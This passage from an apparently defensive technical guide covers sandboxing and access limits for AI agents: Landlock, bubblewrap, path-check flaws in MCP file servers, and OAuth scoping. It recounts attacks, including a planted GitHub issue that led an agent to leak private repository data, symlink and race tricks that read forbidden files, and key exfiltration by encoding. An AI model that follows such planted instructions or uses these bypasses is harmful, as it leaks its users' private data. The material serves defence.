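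Within one set of Landlock rules, a rule can only grant access. If Ana allows a program to read her home folder, no other rule in that set can exclude the bank folder inside it. Salaün recommends granting access as far down the directory tree as possible, for example to a documents folder instead of the entire home folder.

A compromise is to hide a large part of the file system and reopen a small area within it. Anthropic gives a configuration that blocks the home folder except for the current project. This protects forgotten secrets elsewhere in Ana's home folder, but not a backup on an external drive.

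A sandbox that denies all access by default takes work to set up, because someone has to find out what the program needs. Programs open dozens of files that their users don't know about, and some tools don't run in a sandbox at all. Anthropic lists the container tool Docker among those that have to run outside Claude Code's sandbox. Each tool that runs outside regains the access that the sandbox had removed.

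### The network as a source of reading

A policy that limits only file access still lets a program with network access read whatever other computers will send it. The program can also send data out by putting it in the address of a web request. Anthropic therefore uses file and network limits together. Without a network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any private keys it can read, and without a file limit, it could tamper with the system to regain network access.

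The simplest way to limit a program's network access is to remove it entirely. On Linux, a program in a new network namespace cannot reach the internet, because the namespace starts with no connection to the outside. But if Ana wants her agent to look up an exchange rate, the agent needs access to at least one website.

Landlock can't restrict a program to the central bank's website. Its network rules filter connections by port, a number that identifies a kind of service, not by website. Almost all websites use port 443, so a rule that allows connections to the central bank's site also allows connections to nearly every other site.

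The usual solution is a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on behalf of the program inside. The sandbox has no other way out. The sequence in Ana's case would be:

1. The agent's tool asks the proxy for a connection to the central bank's domain, the name of its site.
2. The proxy looks for that name in its list of allowed domains.
3. If the name is on the list, the proxy finds the site's numerical address, connects and passes data in both directions. Otherwise it refuses.

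The proxy must be outside because a program could alter or bypass a proxy that it controlled.

Most web traffic is encrypted, and Claude Code's built-in proxy does not decrypt it. The proxy checks only the site name that the program supplies against the list, so it can allow the central bank's site but cannot limit access to one page of it. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach servers that are not on the list, because the proxy does not verify the supplied name. An organisation that needs more certainty can install its own proxy that decrypts the traffic, inspects it and records requests. The programs in the sandbox then have to accept that proxy's certificate, and the proxy can read everything they send.

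How much access each entry on the list gives depends on the site. The central bank publishes its own figures, but a code-hosting site such as GitHub holds text that anyone can upload, so allowing the whole domain comes close to giving broad access. Anthropic gives GitHub as an example of a domain that could let data leak out. It could also let hostile instructions in.

#### Looking up names

Before a program can connect to a site by name, a network service called the domain name system (DNS) must translate the name into a numerical address. The lookup goes to a DNS server, which may pass it on to a server run by the domain's owner. The owner sees the requested name and chooses the reply, so lookups can carry small amounts of data in both directions, even if the program never connects to the site.

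A sandbox that blocks web connections but allows DNS lookups still has a channel to the outside. The channel carries little information at a time, but small amounts add up, as with the yes-or-no questions about Ana's salary. In the arrangement above, the program gives the proxy a name, and only the proxy performs lookups, after checking the list, so the program needs no access to DNS.

Landlock's documentation shows how easily a policy can miss this. Its example permits DNS by opening port 53, which lets the program contact that port on any machine, not just a trusted DNS server. Most DNS lookups use UDP, and until recently Landlock could restrict only TCP, a different network protocol. A policy written for an older kernel could therefore forbid all TCP connections and still leave DNS open.

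### What Landlock can restrict today

Landlock first appeared in Linux 5.13 and has gained abilities in numbered interface versions, several of which affect what a program can read.

| Interface version | What a policy can newly restrict or do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Opening files and listing folders |
| 4 | TCP connections, by port |
| 8 | Apply one policy to all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | Connections to other programs through sockets that have a path |
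| 10 | UDP messages, by port |
| 12 | Creating or joining namespaces, and using individual administrator's privileges |

The documentation for Linux 7.2 goes up to version 10, and the October 2026 edition of Salaün's guide describes version 12. The restriction on namespaces matters because a process that creates a user namespace gets administrator privileges inside it, which exposes more kernel code to attack.

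A program can check which version of Landlock the kernel supports. Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, where the program applies whatever restrictions are available and runs anyway. His sample code continues without any restriction if the kernel doesn't offer Landlock at all. This makes sense for a developer who wants to add some protection to an application on every machine. It is wrong for Ana if she is relying on the limit, because she would have no sign that it was missing. Her launcher should refuse to start the program if the limit can't be enforced. Claude Code has a setting that does this for organisations that require its sandbox.

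### A policy for the invoices

The following bubblewrap command runs total-invoices, a program that reads the invoices and prints their sum. The command assumes a Linux system that keeps its programs and libraries under /usr, as most now do.

```
bwrap \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/bin /bin \
  --symlink usr/lib /lib \
  --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc \
  --dev /dev \
  --tmpfs /tmp \
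  --ro-bind /home/ana/invoices /invoices \
  --unshare-all \
  --clearenv \
  --setenv PATH /usr/bin \
  --chdir /invoices \
  --new-session \
  --die-with-parent \
  /usr/local/bin/total-invoices
```

The option --ro-bind attaches an existing folder for reading only.

| Line | What the program can read | What is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| bwrap | Nothing, since the tree is empty | Every file on the machine |
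| --ro-bind /usr | Installed programs and their libraries | System settings in /etc, logs in /var, external drives |
| --symlink (three lines) | The same files under the older paths that many programs use | No change |
| --proc | Details of the sandbox's own processes and of the machine as a whole | Ana's other processes, thanks to --unshare-all |
| --dev | A few basic devices, such as the source of random numbers | The raw disks, the camera and the microphone |
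| --tmpfs /tmp | An empty folder for temporary files | Temporary files of Ana's other programs |
| --ro-bind /home/ana/invoices | Every invoice, under the path /invoices | The rest of her home folder, including her bank statement, tax return and private keys |
| --unshare-all | No additional data | The internet, the local network and memory that other programs share |
| --clearenv and --setenv | The current folder's name and the place to look for programs | Passwords and tokens in Ana's environment variables |

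The last three options start the program in the invoices folder, detach it from Ana's terminal, and end it if bubblewrap or the process that launched bubblewrap ends. They don't let the program read anything more.

The line for /usr is there because almost every program depends on shared libraries. When total-invoices starts, the system loads libraries for tasks such as handling text and doing arithmetic, and without them the program would fail before it reached the first invoice. These files rarely contain secrets, but they are inputs, so an update that changes how a library reads PDF files may change the total even if the invoices stay the same.

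Restricting which files a program can open does not protect environment variables. These are named pieces of text that a process receives from whatever started it, and developers often use them to hold access tokens and passwords. They are in the program's memory from the start, so it can read them without opening a file. Anthropic notes that commands in Claude Code's sandbox inherit them by default, including any credentials. According to Debian's copy of the bubblewrap manual, the --clearenv option removes every variable except PWD, which holds the current folder, though a later --setenv can add others.

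Besides the invoices, the program can still read the clock and get random numbers. Through /proc, it can also see how busy the whole machine is, which the timing channels Lampson described could use. If total-invoices works without /proc, Ana can remove the /proc line.

A Landlock policy for the same job would restrict reading, listing and running files, as well as TCP and UDP. It would permit reading and running under /usr and reading under the invoices folder. Either policy would stop the program from opening the bank statement. With Landlock alone, though, the program could still learn the statement's size and date, and it would keep Ana's environment variables unless the launcher cleared them. The two mechanisms can be used together, since an access succeeds only if Landlock and every other control permit it.

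If total-invoices is a tool that an agent calls, the harness and its connection to the model are outside this sandbox. The tool's output still goes to the model, and if another company runs the model, that company receives the text. Anthropic says that isolation does not change what Claude Code sends to the model. The sandbox therefore protects the bank statement but doesn't keep the invoices on Ana's machine.

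### Child processes and later changes

Child processes inherit namespaces, Landlock rules, seccomp filters and Seatbelt profiles. Otherwise, a process could avoid its limits by starting another process. If total-invoices starts a separate program to extract text from a PDF, that program has access to the same small directory tree.

By default, a Landlock policy covers the thread that requested it and any threads or processes it starts later, but not other threads already running in the same process. Version 8 of the Landlock interface added an option to cover every thread in the process. A service that was running before the sandbox was created doesn't inherit the policy either, so if the sandboxed program can ask it to read a file, the service does so with its own permissions.

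A program cannot undo most of these restrictions once they apply to it. A process under Landlock can stack up to 16 layers of rules, and every layer must allow an access. With seccomp, a process can add filters if the existing ones allow it, and the strictest result applies. This suits a program that needs wide access only briefly. It can read its settings, then give up access to everything except the invoices before opening any of them, since an invoice might contain hostile text.

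People and programs outside the sandbox can loosen its limits. An owner can add to the proxy's list of allowed domains at any time, and a Claude Code user who approves a new domain during a session widens what later commands can read. Sandboxed programs must therefore be unable to change the settings that define their sandbox. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from writing to its settings files, because otherwise a command could loosen the policy for the next command.

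The set of files a fixed policy covers can also change. Both bubblewrap and Landlock give access to a folder, including any files added after launch. If Ana saves her bank statement in the invoices folder while the program is running, the program can read it immediately.

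## Restricting a program to allowed directories

An allowed directory is a folder whose contents a program may read, while anything outside it is off limits. The kernel can enforce this limit with Landlock or a mount namespace, but many programs, including the file tools of AI agents, check paths themselves. Such a program receives a path from an untrusted source, such as a website visitor or a language model, and decides whether the path is inside the folder. If it wrongly accepts a path, the kernel won't block the read, because the user who started the program is allowed to read the files outside the folder too.

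### Names and objects

A path is a name. To open a file, the kernel looks up each part of the path in turn until it reaches an object, the file as stored on disk. The user wants to control which objects a program reads, but the program has only a name to check. Several names can lead to the same object, and a name can lead to different objects at different times. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many attacks on coding agents to this difference between names and objects. In these attacks, a check approves a name, and a later step resolves it to an object that nobody approved.

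### Building the check

Suppose Ana's agent has a tool that should read only /data/ana. The /data folder also contains /data/bank and /data/ana-old, a backup with old passwords.

The simplest check tests whether the requested path begins with "/data/ana". This refuses /data/bank/statement.pdf but accepts /data/ana-old/passwords.txt, which begins with the same nine characters. The tool should compare whole folder names instead, which it can do by accepting a path only if it is exactly /data/ana or begins with "/data/ana/", including the final slash.

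The path /data/ana/../bank/statement.pdf passes that test. Two dots mean "the folder above", so the kernel goes into /data/ana, back up to /data, and down into /data/bank. The tool therefore has to work out where the dots lead before it compares the path.

Resolving ".." by editing the text of a path is unreliable because of symbolic links. A symbolic link is a small file that contains another path, which the kernel normally follows. If /data/ana/recent is a link to /data/bank/2025, then /data/ana/recent/../statement.pdf leads to /data/bank/statement.pdf. A program that only edits the text would remove "recent/.." and get /data/ana/statement.pdf instead.

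The tool should get the real path from the operating system, with every link followed and every ".." resolved, and compare it with the real path of the allowed folder. This also helps on a Mac, where the file system usually ignores case. As Commey notes, the real path of .ENV there comes back as .env, the name a rule is likely to mention.

Even a correct answer can become outdated. Programmers call this a check-then-use race, and it can happen as follows:

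1. The tool looks up /data/ana/work/statement.pdf, finds that "work" is an ordinary folder, and approves the path.
2. Another process renames "work" and puts a link to /data/bank in its place.
3. The tool opens the approved path, and the kernel follows the new link to Ana's bank statement.

An agent that can run programs can start the second process itself. Commey tested this with a Python script that started a background process, which kept swapping a folder while the agent read files through it. The attack succeeded in all ten trials when the system neither guarded against links at the moment a file was opened nor banned background processes. With either defence, it failed in all ten.

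Checking again just before opening the file only makes the gap shorter. To close it, the kernel must do the check and the lookup together. Linux offers this through the system call openat2, which takes a handle to a folder, a path relative to that folder, and flags that control the lookup. In outline:

```
folder = open("/data/ana", as a directory)
file   = openat2(folder, "work/statement.pdf",
                 read only, RESOLVE_BENEATH)
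```

According to Debian's copy of the manual, the RESOLVE_BENEATH flag makes a lookup fail if any part of it leads outside the folder. The lookup also fails at any link that contains a full path, even one that points back into /data/ana, so some harmless links stop working. The handle keeps referring to the same folder even if someone renames it or puts another folder in its place.

According to the manual page *openat2(2)*, these flags are mainly meant to let trusted programs restrict how the kernel resolves untrusted paths. Sarai, who wrote the kernel patch, says tools that unpack archives are an obvious use and credits the idea to FreeBSD's Capsicum project. On macOS, Commey's software gets a similar result by opening each folder relative to the one before and refusing links at every step.

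| Request | Where it leads | First check that refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| /data/ana-old/passwords.txt | The backup next door | Comparing whole folder names |
| /data/ana/../bank/statement.pdf | The bank folder | Working out the two dots |
| /data/ana/recent/march.pdf, where "recent" is a link | The bank folder | Following links before comparing |
| /data/ana/work/statement.pdf, where "work" becomes a link after the check | The bank folder | Opening beneath a folder handle |
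| /data/ana/notes.pdf, a hard link to the bank statement | The bank statement itself | None of these |

### Hard links and mounts

A hard link is a second name for the same file. The file system identifies each file by its inode number, and a folder lists names and their inode numbers. If /data/ana/notes.pdf and /data/bank/statement.pdf have the same inode number on the same disk, they are one file, and neither name is the original. The lookup of notes.pdf never leaves /data/ana, so RESOLVE_BENEATH does not block it.

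The tool can check how many names a file has, but finding the other names may require searching the whole disk. Commey therefore requires a person's approval before the agent reads any file with more than one name. This causes some needless interruptions, because Git, the version-control tool that most programmers use, may create hard links when it copies a repository on the same disk.

Hard links are harder for an attacker to plant than symbolic ones. An attacker can send a symbolic link in a Git repository but not a hard link, and a hard link can't point to a file on another disk. Linux can also stop users from making hard links to files they neither own nor have permission to read and write. That setting doesn't help Ana if the attacker's program runs under her account, since she owns the bank statement.

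Mounts cause a similar problem for whole folders. An administrator can make /data/bank also appear at /data/ana/shared, and the lookup again stays inside the allowed folder. Another openat2 flag, RESOLVE_NO_XDEV, blocks lookups that cross into anything mounted, but this would include an external drive that Ana had attached there on purpose. Since mounting usually requires an administrator's rights, a mount can often be treated as a deliberate decision to share. Bubblewrap shares the invoices folder this way, by mounting it in an otherwise empty tree.

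### Unveil and Deno

Programmers don't have to write these checks themselves. OpenBSD, a Unix-like operating system, has a system call named unveil with which a program limits its own view of the disk. The first call hides every path except the one it names, and further calls can add more. For Ana's tool, the programmer would write:

```
unveil("/data/ana", "r");
unveil(NULL, NULL);
```

The "r" permits reading, and the second line prevents the program from adding anything later. If the program then tries to open the bank statement, the kernel returns an error saying that no such file exists. A real program would usually need a few more paths, such as the path to its settings.

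Unveil tracks a folder by its identity but a single file by its name. If someone deletes the unveiled folder /data/ana and creates a new one with the same name, the program can't see the new one. But if someone replaces a file that was unveiled individually, the program can read the replacement, whatever it contains. This suits programs such as text editors, many of which save a document by writing a new file and giving it the old name.

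Deno, which runs programs written in JavaScript and TypeScript, leaves the choice to the person who starts the program. By default, a program's code can't read files at all. Ana can permit one folder:

```
deno run --allow-read=/data/ana total.ts
```

She can also exclude part of an allowed folder with --deny-read, which takes priority. The permission applies to all code in the process, so a library that total.ts uses can read the folder too.

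The kernel enforces unveil, whereas Deno checks access in the same process that runs the program. If Ana also lets the program start other programs, those run with her ordinary rights, without Deno's read limit. But unveil requires someone to change the program's source code, while Ana can use Deno's option on a program whose code she has never read.

### The MCP filesystem server

The Model Context Protocol's standard example of restricting a program to allowed directories is its filesystem server, which Anthropic published to let a model read, write, search and list files. The user names the allowed directories when starting the server. According to Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, a copy of the server's instructions, the harness can also supply a list while the server is running, and that list replaces the user's.

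*EscapeRoute* describes how Beber, working for the security company Cymulate, found two flaws in the server's path check in 2025. One, CVE-2025-53110, was the plain text comparison described above. With /private/tmp/allow_dir as the allowed folder, Beber asked Claude to list /private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials, and it did. A second researcher found the same flaw independently. That researcher's report, Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, gives a more ordinary example, in which a user who allowed /mnt/finance/data also gave access to /mnt/finance/data-archived. People often name folders this way, so an attacker didn't have to prepare anything.

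The other flaw, CVE-2025-53109, involved symbolic links. The server did look up the real path, and it did notice when a link led outside. It then let the request through because of how it handled errors:

1. The server looked up where the link led, for example to /etc/sudoers, which controls who may act as administrator.
2. It found that this was outside the allowed folders and raised an error.
3. The code that received the error had been written for a different case, a new file that doesn't exist yet and so has no real path. For such a file, the sensible test is whether its parent folder is allowed.
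4. The server applied that test to the folder containing the link, found that it was allowed, and approved the request.

In Beber's demonstration, a user with few rights planted the link, and Claude, running for a user with more rights, read the file. The server could also write through links, and Beber used this to install a file that made macOS start the Calculator at the next login. An attacker could have run other programs in the same way. During the tests, Claude read a folder that was not on its list and then commented that this might be a security vulnerability.

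Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released the fix on 1 July. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) advises users to upgrade to version 2025.7.1. The fixed check compares whole folder names and tests the parent folder only if the requested file doesn't exist. The server still opens the returned path in a separate step, so a race remains possible when reading.

Other file servers for agents have had similar faults. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-67366* describes a Sylphx server that checked the path before following links, then read the file with a function that follows them. Openwall's *Vulnerability report* (2026) covers a server whose instructions described "Sandboxed filesystem access". Its search tool checked the folder where a search began but not the links inside it, so it returned text from files outside the allowed directory.

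An attacker can plant a link without having an account on Ana's machine. HiddenLayer's *Symlink Bypass in File System MCP Server Leading to Arbitrary Filesystem Read* (2025) explains how a link can arrive inside a repository that a programmer downloads. The company demonstrated this on the coding assistant Qodo Gen, using a repository that contained a link to a folder elsewhere on the victim's disk.

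These checks cover only the tool that performs them. If the agent has another tool that runs shell commands, it can use that tool to read files outside the allowed directories.

### Roots

A harness can send its list to the filesystem server through an MCP feature called roots. In MCP's terms, the harness contains a client, which connects to servers that provide tools. A root is a folder or file that the client identifies to a server as relevant, such as the project Ana has open in her editor.

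The Model Context Protocol doesn't enforce roots. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2025), from the November 2025 specification, said that roots "define the boundaries of where servers can operate". The July 2026 version, *Roots* (2026), instead calls them "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism" and says that servers should respect the boundaries but doesn't require it. The official TypeScript library doesn't enforce them either. Model Context Protocol's *Provide roots* explains that a server reaches the disk with its own permissions, whatever the list of roots contains.

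The effect of a root therefore depends on the server. The filesystem server uses the list to determine what it will open, so a client that sends a broad list widens the limit Ana set when she started the server. Another server might ignore the list and read her entire home folder.

The July 2026 specification also deprecates roots, so new software should not adopt them and existing software should move to something else. Van Gent proposed the change in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (2026), arguing that few clients and servers used roots and that their advisory status made them less useful. He also saw a small security benefit in removing them, because the list of roots tells a server how the user's files are organised. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest date for a specification without roots.

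The recommended replacements are to pass folders in each tool request or to set them in the server's configuration. Configuration is better for limiting reads, because the model may have chosen the folder named in a tool request. Both options still need a correct path check. Model Context Protocol's *path_security* recommends that server developers use safe_join, a function now included in the official Python library that rejects a path leading outside a given folder. The recommended code checks the path before opening it, so a race is still possible if another process can change the folder in between.

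### Binding the decision to the object

Commey's paper, from October 2026, proposes a system in which every decision applies to an object. The system runs the agent in a sandbox, called a cell, with no direct access to the project's files. The agent sends each request to a broker, a separate program that reads files, runs programs and contacts websites on the agent's behalf.

For example, a project might contain passwords in a file called .env and a symbolic link to it called config.txt. If the agent asks to read config.txt, the broker follows the link and records the inode number of .env. Its rules require approval to read .env, so it shows a person the request "read .env" instead of the harmless name the agent used. If the person approves, the broker opens the file without following any links and returns the contents only if the inode number matches the recorded one. The approval works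 once, and it fails if the link now points elsewhere.

The broker starts programs in a macOS sandbox with rules generated from the same policy. The sandbox checks files by path, so a hard link could bypass it. The broker therefore refuses to start any program while a file in the project has more than one name.

Commey compared the system with simpler ones on 74 scripted attacks, including imitations of 10 publicly reported incidents. An attack counted as successful only if it achieved its goal, such as getting a secret marker out of a protected file. The allowlist in the table limits paths, programs and websites by name. The command sandbox imitates those that current coding agents put around shell commands. Harmless operations are single steps, such as editing a file, and workflows are sequences of these steps.

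| System | Successful attacks (of 74) | Successful file-system attacks (of 15) | Harmless operations completed (of 46) | Workflows completed (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74 | 15 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowlist | 66 | 11 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 56 | 7 | 46 | 7 |
| Broker without the cell | 12 | 0 | 43 | 4 |
| Broker and cell | 2 | 0 | 43 | 4 |

The full system blocked 58 attacks and held another 14 for a person to review. Those 14 count as contained only because the reviewer in the test never approved them, and Commey did not study how well real reviewers would judge such requests. In the two successful attacks, the agent sent an access key to a permitted website, once encoded and once in two halves. Path checks can't prevent this because the agent was allowed to hold the key and to contact the site.

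Without the cell, the broker failed to stop any of the 10 attacks in which the agent bypassed it. A file tool with a perfect path check has the same weakness if the agent can open files some other way. When Commey removed the step that resolves names to the objects they refer to, five more attacks succeeded, including reads of .env through a symbolic link and through a hard link.

The protection blocked three ordinary workflows, which needed to start further processes, set up a separate Python environment, or use a Git shortcut that commits changed files without a separate selection step. The 46 operations also produced eight requests for approval. A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds, mostly because the broker saves a record to disk to prevent replays. A short Python program takes 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0. These delays would hardly affect an agent that waits seconds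 for each reply from a model, but they would noticeably slow a tool that reads thousands of small files, since one client manages only about 200 small reads per second.

The attack figures probably overstate how well the design works. Commey wrote both the system and the tests, chose the kinds of attack the system was meant to stop, and used one small Python project. The command sandbox approximated commercial ones, and no real agent took part. But the paper also reports eight flaws that Commey found in his own software, seven of which came from confusing a name with the object it refers to. In one, a person approved reading a test certificate through a link, and the agent then pointed the link at .env and used the same approval. This suggests that ordinary file tools contain the same mistake, since a system built to avoid it contained it seven times.

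### When the same contents have several names

Even when an access check examines the right file, it can miss a copy of that file. Suppose Ana once committed passwords.txt to a Git project, then deleted the file and committed the deletion. Because Git keeps every committed version for users to return to, the old version is still in the project's .git folder. If the agent is allowed to read the whole project, it is allowed to read that folder too.

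Getting the passwords back takes one command. If Ana deleted the file in her latest commit, this prints the version from just before:

```
git show HEAD~1:passwords.txt
```

Every file that Git opens is inside the allowed directory, and no link or race is involved. Git compresses what it stores and names it by a hash, so searching the folder for the name passwords.txt or for one of the passwords would probably find nothing. An inode check doesn't help either, because the stored version is a different object from the file Ana deleted. Commey's rules let an agent use "git show" and "git log" without approval, and none of the 74 attacks involves recovering an old version of a protected file. Designers of coding tests for AI face the same problem when a repository's history contains the answer.

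Blocking those two commands wouldn't be enough, since any program that can read the .git folder can decode its contents. Ana could give the agent a copy of the project without that folder, but then the agent couldn't use the history to find out when a bug appeared. A shallow clone, a Git copy that contains only the most recent commits, keeps some of Git's functions and leaves out the old file if it starts after the deletion. She could also rewrite the history to remove the file, although other people's copies of the repository would still contain it. She should change any passwords in the file in any case, so that the ones in every old copy stop working.

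## Limiting what an API token can read

Ana might keep her invoices with an online storage service instead of on her own disk. A sandbox's proxy can allow or block the whole service, but it usually can't distinguish between invoices inside encrypted traffic. The service itself has to limit what a program may read, based on the access token sent with each request.

### From the consent screen to a refused request

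OAuth distinguishes the authorization server, which issues tokens, from the service that holds the data, although one company often runs both. Suppose an invoice agent wants to read the files Ana keeps at files.example.com. Following the sequence in Hardt's standard, this is what happens:

1. The agent sends Ana's browser to the authorization server, along with the agent's identifier and the scope it wants, files:read.
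2. Ana logs in there and sees a consent screen with the agent's name and a description such as "Read your files". She approves.
3. The authorization server sends her browser back to the agent with a temporary code. The agent exchanges the code for an access token.
4. The agent asks the storage service for march.pdf and attaches the token.
5. The service checks the token and returns the file.
6. The agent tries to save its total as a new file. Saving requires the scope files:write, so the service refuses.

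The check in step 5 has several parts:

| Part of the token | Example | What the service checks |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Made with the authorization server's key | Nobody has forged or altered the token |
| User | Ana | The requested file is one Ana may read |
| Audience | files.example.com | The token is meant for this service |
| Expiry | One hour after issue | The hour is not over |
| Scope | files:read | The scope covers the requested operation |

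The service repeats this check for every request. Web services refuse a request with status code 401 if the token is missing, invalid or expired, and with 403 if the token is valid but doesn't permit the request. A 403 reply can also include the error "insufficient_scope" and the scope that the agent lacks, so that the agent can ask Ana for it.

Some tokens contain all this information and a signature, while others are random strings that the service looks up. If Ana withdraws her consent, a service that looks up each token can refuse it immediately, but one that checks only the signature and expiry will keep accepting it until the hour is over. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about this kind of shortcut.

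Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, so the expiry time limits the damage from a stolen one. But the agent may also have a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking Ana again. An agent with a one-hour token may keep its access for months this way. According to Hardt, the new tokens can have the same scope or a narrower one.

### Operations and categories

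The token in this example would also let the agent read Ana's bank statement, if she keeps it with the same service, because the scope files:read allows one operation, reading, on all her files. Other scopes cover a whole category of data. Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig's *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* lists some that are in use, including "email", "user_photos" and "channels:read", none of which is limited to a single message or photo.

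In Google Drive, an app with the scope drive.readonly can see and download every file in the user's Drive, while an app with drive.file can reach only files that it created or that the user has opened with it or chosen for it. The user chooses files in a file picker, a window that Google controls and that shows the user's whole Drive. The app receives access to the selected files and no information about the others.

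With a picker, the user grants permission to read a file by choosing it. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of this idea. Roesner and colleagues proposed in 2012 that when a user drags a file onto an upload area, the system should treat this as permission to upload only that file. Ana doesn't have to answer an abstract question about scopes, and the program can't access files she didn't pick. The drawback is that she has to know which files the task needs. If an agent discovers halfway through that it also needs last year's price list, it has to stop and ask her.

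The narrower Drive scope lets the app edit and delete the chosen files, whereas drive.readonly permits no changes. The set of files the app can access also grows as Ana picks more for later tasks, unless she removes the app's access.

GitHub has two kinds of personal access token, which a user creates on the website and pastes into a program. Classic tokens have scopes like those above. The "repo" scope permits reading and writing in every repository the user can access, including private ones, and no classic scope gives read-only access to private code. With a fine-grained token, the user selects repositories and sets permissions for each kind of data, such as "read" for code and "read and write" for issues. Every fine-grained token can also read all public repositories on GitHub.

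| Token | What a program can read with it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Drive, drive.readonly | Every file in Ana's Drive | Broad, within Drive |
| Drive, drive.file, after Ana picks one invoice | That invoice, and any files from earlier uses of the app | Pinhole at first, scoped as the files add up |
| GitHub classic, repo | Every repository Ana can access | Broad, within GitHub |
| GitHub fine-grained, one repository | That repository and everything public | Scoped for private data, broad for public text |

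### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) shows what can go wrong with a broad token. The security company set up a test account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. It then used GitHub's MCP server to connect the account to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus.

Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. Invariant Labs posted one that contained hidden instructions for the agent. The user then made an ordinary request, asking the agent to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories, and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the user's private projects, a plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

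The agent could read the private repositories because GitHub's MCP server works on the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. The attack didn't exploit an error in the server. GitHub checked each request correctly, but the token permitted far more than reading the Pacman issues. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into misusing its own rights. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

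Either of two token settings would have prevented the leak:

- A fine-grained token for the Pacman repository alone. The agent could still have followed the planted instructions, but GitHub would have refused its requests for the private repositories.
- A classic token with the scope "public_repo" in place of "repo". This permits reading and writing in public repositories only.

Removing write access would have been less reliable. It would have blocked the pull request, but the salary would already have been in the model's context, and the agent might have had another tool that could send it out.

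In the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*, losvedir found the attack unsurprising, since an agent can do whatever its credential allows and GitHub already lets users limit a token to one repository. That is right about this case, but limiting the token helps less if a developer wants one agent to answer public issues and also work on private code, because the token then has to cover both. Invariant Labs suggests a rule that limits the agent to one repository per session, which would stop data from passing between repositories. The company also complains that ordinary token permissions are too rigid, but it has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells software that enforces such rules.

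The demonstration was a single attack on a model now more than a year old, and newer models may be harder to trick. But GitHub would refuse a request outside the token's limits regardless of which model sent it.

### Narrowing a token further

#### Which service

A token needs a limit on where it works as well as on what it permits. Suppose Ana's agent has one token that both her calendar service and her contacts service accept. A dishonest calendar service can use the token it receives from the agent to read her contacts.

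Resource indicators limit a token to the service it is intended for. The agent includes the service's address in its token request, and the authorization server makes that address the token's audience. In an example from Campbell and colleagues, the user approves access to calendar and contacts together. The agent first gets a one-hour token with the scope "calendar" for the calendar service, then uses its refresh token to get a separate one for contacts. Campbell and colleagues advise against putting several services in one request, because the resulting token permits every listed scope at every listed service.

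A token's audience identifies the service, or at most one customer's section of a shared service, so it doesn't restrict which of Ana's appointments the agent can read.

#### Which items

Rich Authorization Requests let a program describe the data it wants in more detail. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, explain that scopes are adequate for a request such as reading a user's profile, but not for a request to read one directory and write to one file. Their standard adds a field called authorization_details, which holds structured data. Adapted to Ana's invoices, one of their examples becomes:

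```
{
  "type": "https://files.example.com/access",
  "permissions": [
    { "path": "/invoices", "access": ["read"] },
    { "path": "/invoices/total.txt",
      "access": ["read", "write"] }
  ]
}
```

The authorization server shows Ana these details on the consent screen and attaches them to the token if she approves. The storage service can then let the agent read march.pdf and save its total, but not read the bank statement. This is scoped access, while a request for a single file would be pinhole access.

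In this format, each object in a request permits every combination of the values it lists. An agent that only needs to read the contacts and write to the photos has to send two separate objects, because a single object listing "read", "write", "contacts" and "photos" would also let it write to the contacts.

Each service also defines its own fields, so there is no standard way to tell whether one request is broader than another. The standard doesn't provide a way for a service to report which details a program's token lacks, as the insufficient_scope error does for scopes. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), which is still a draft, proposes a way to do this and a way for programs to look up which fields a service accepts. An agent would need both to connect to services it wasn't set up for in advance.

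#### Restrictions that the holder adds

To get a narrower token under OAuth, a program has to go back to the authorization server. A macaroon, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, is a token that its holder can narrow alone. It consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The service makes the first signature with a secret key K. Each new caveat then produces a new signature from the previous one:

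s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "folder is /invoices")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "before 17:00 today")

HMAC combines a key and a text into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. A macaroon contains only the latest signature, here s₂. Whoever holds it can add a third caveat, because that requires only s₂. To remove the second caveat, the holder would need s₁, which can't be computed from s₂. The service knows K, so it can recalculate the whole chain, compare the result with the signature it received, and check that every caveat is true.

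Ana's harness could therefore keep a macaroon for all her files and give each tool a copy limited to one folder for ten minutes, without contacting the service. This works only if the tool can't read the original and the service can interpret the caveats. Sharma and colleagues point out that caveats must also be specific when someone adds them. A caveat can limit an amount to 100 dollars, but not to a quarter of whatever the balance turns out to be.

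#### Which rows

Many services keep all their customers' data in shared database tables. A program that can read the table of invoices can then read everyone's. Some databases can restrict access by row. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator could write:

```
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_invoices ON invoices
  FOR SELECT USING (owner = current_user);
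```

The database then applies the condition to every query. If a program connected as Ana requests all invoices, it gets only hers, even if the programmer forgot to filter the list or an attacker changed the query.

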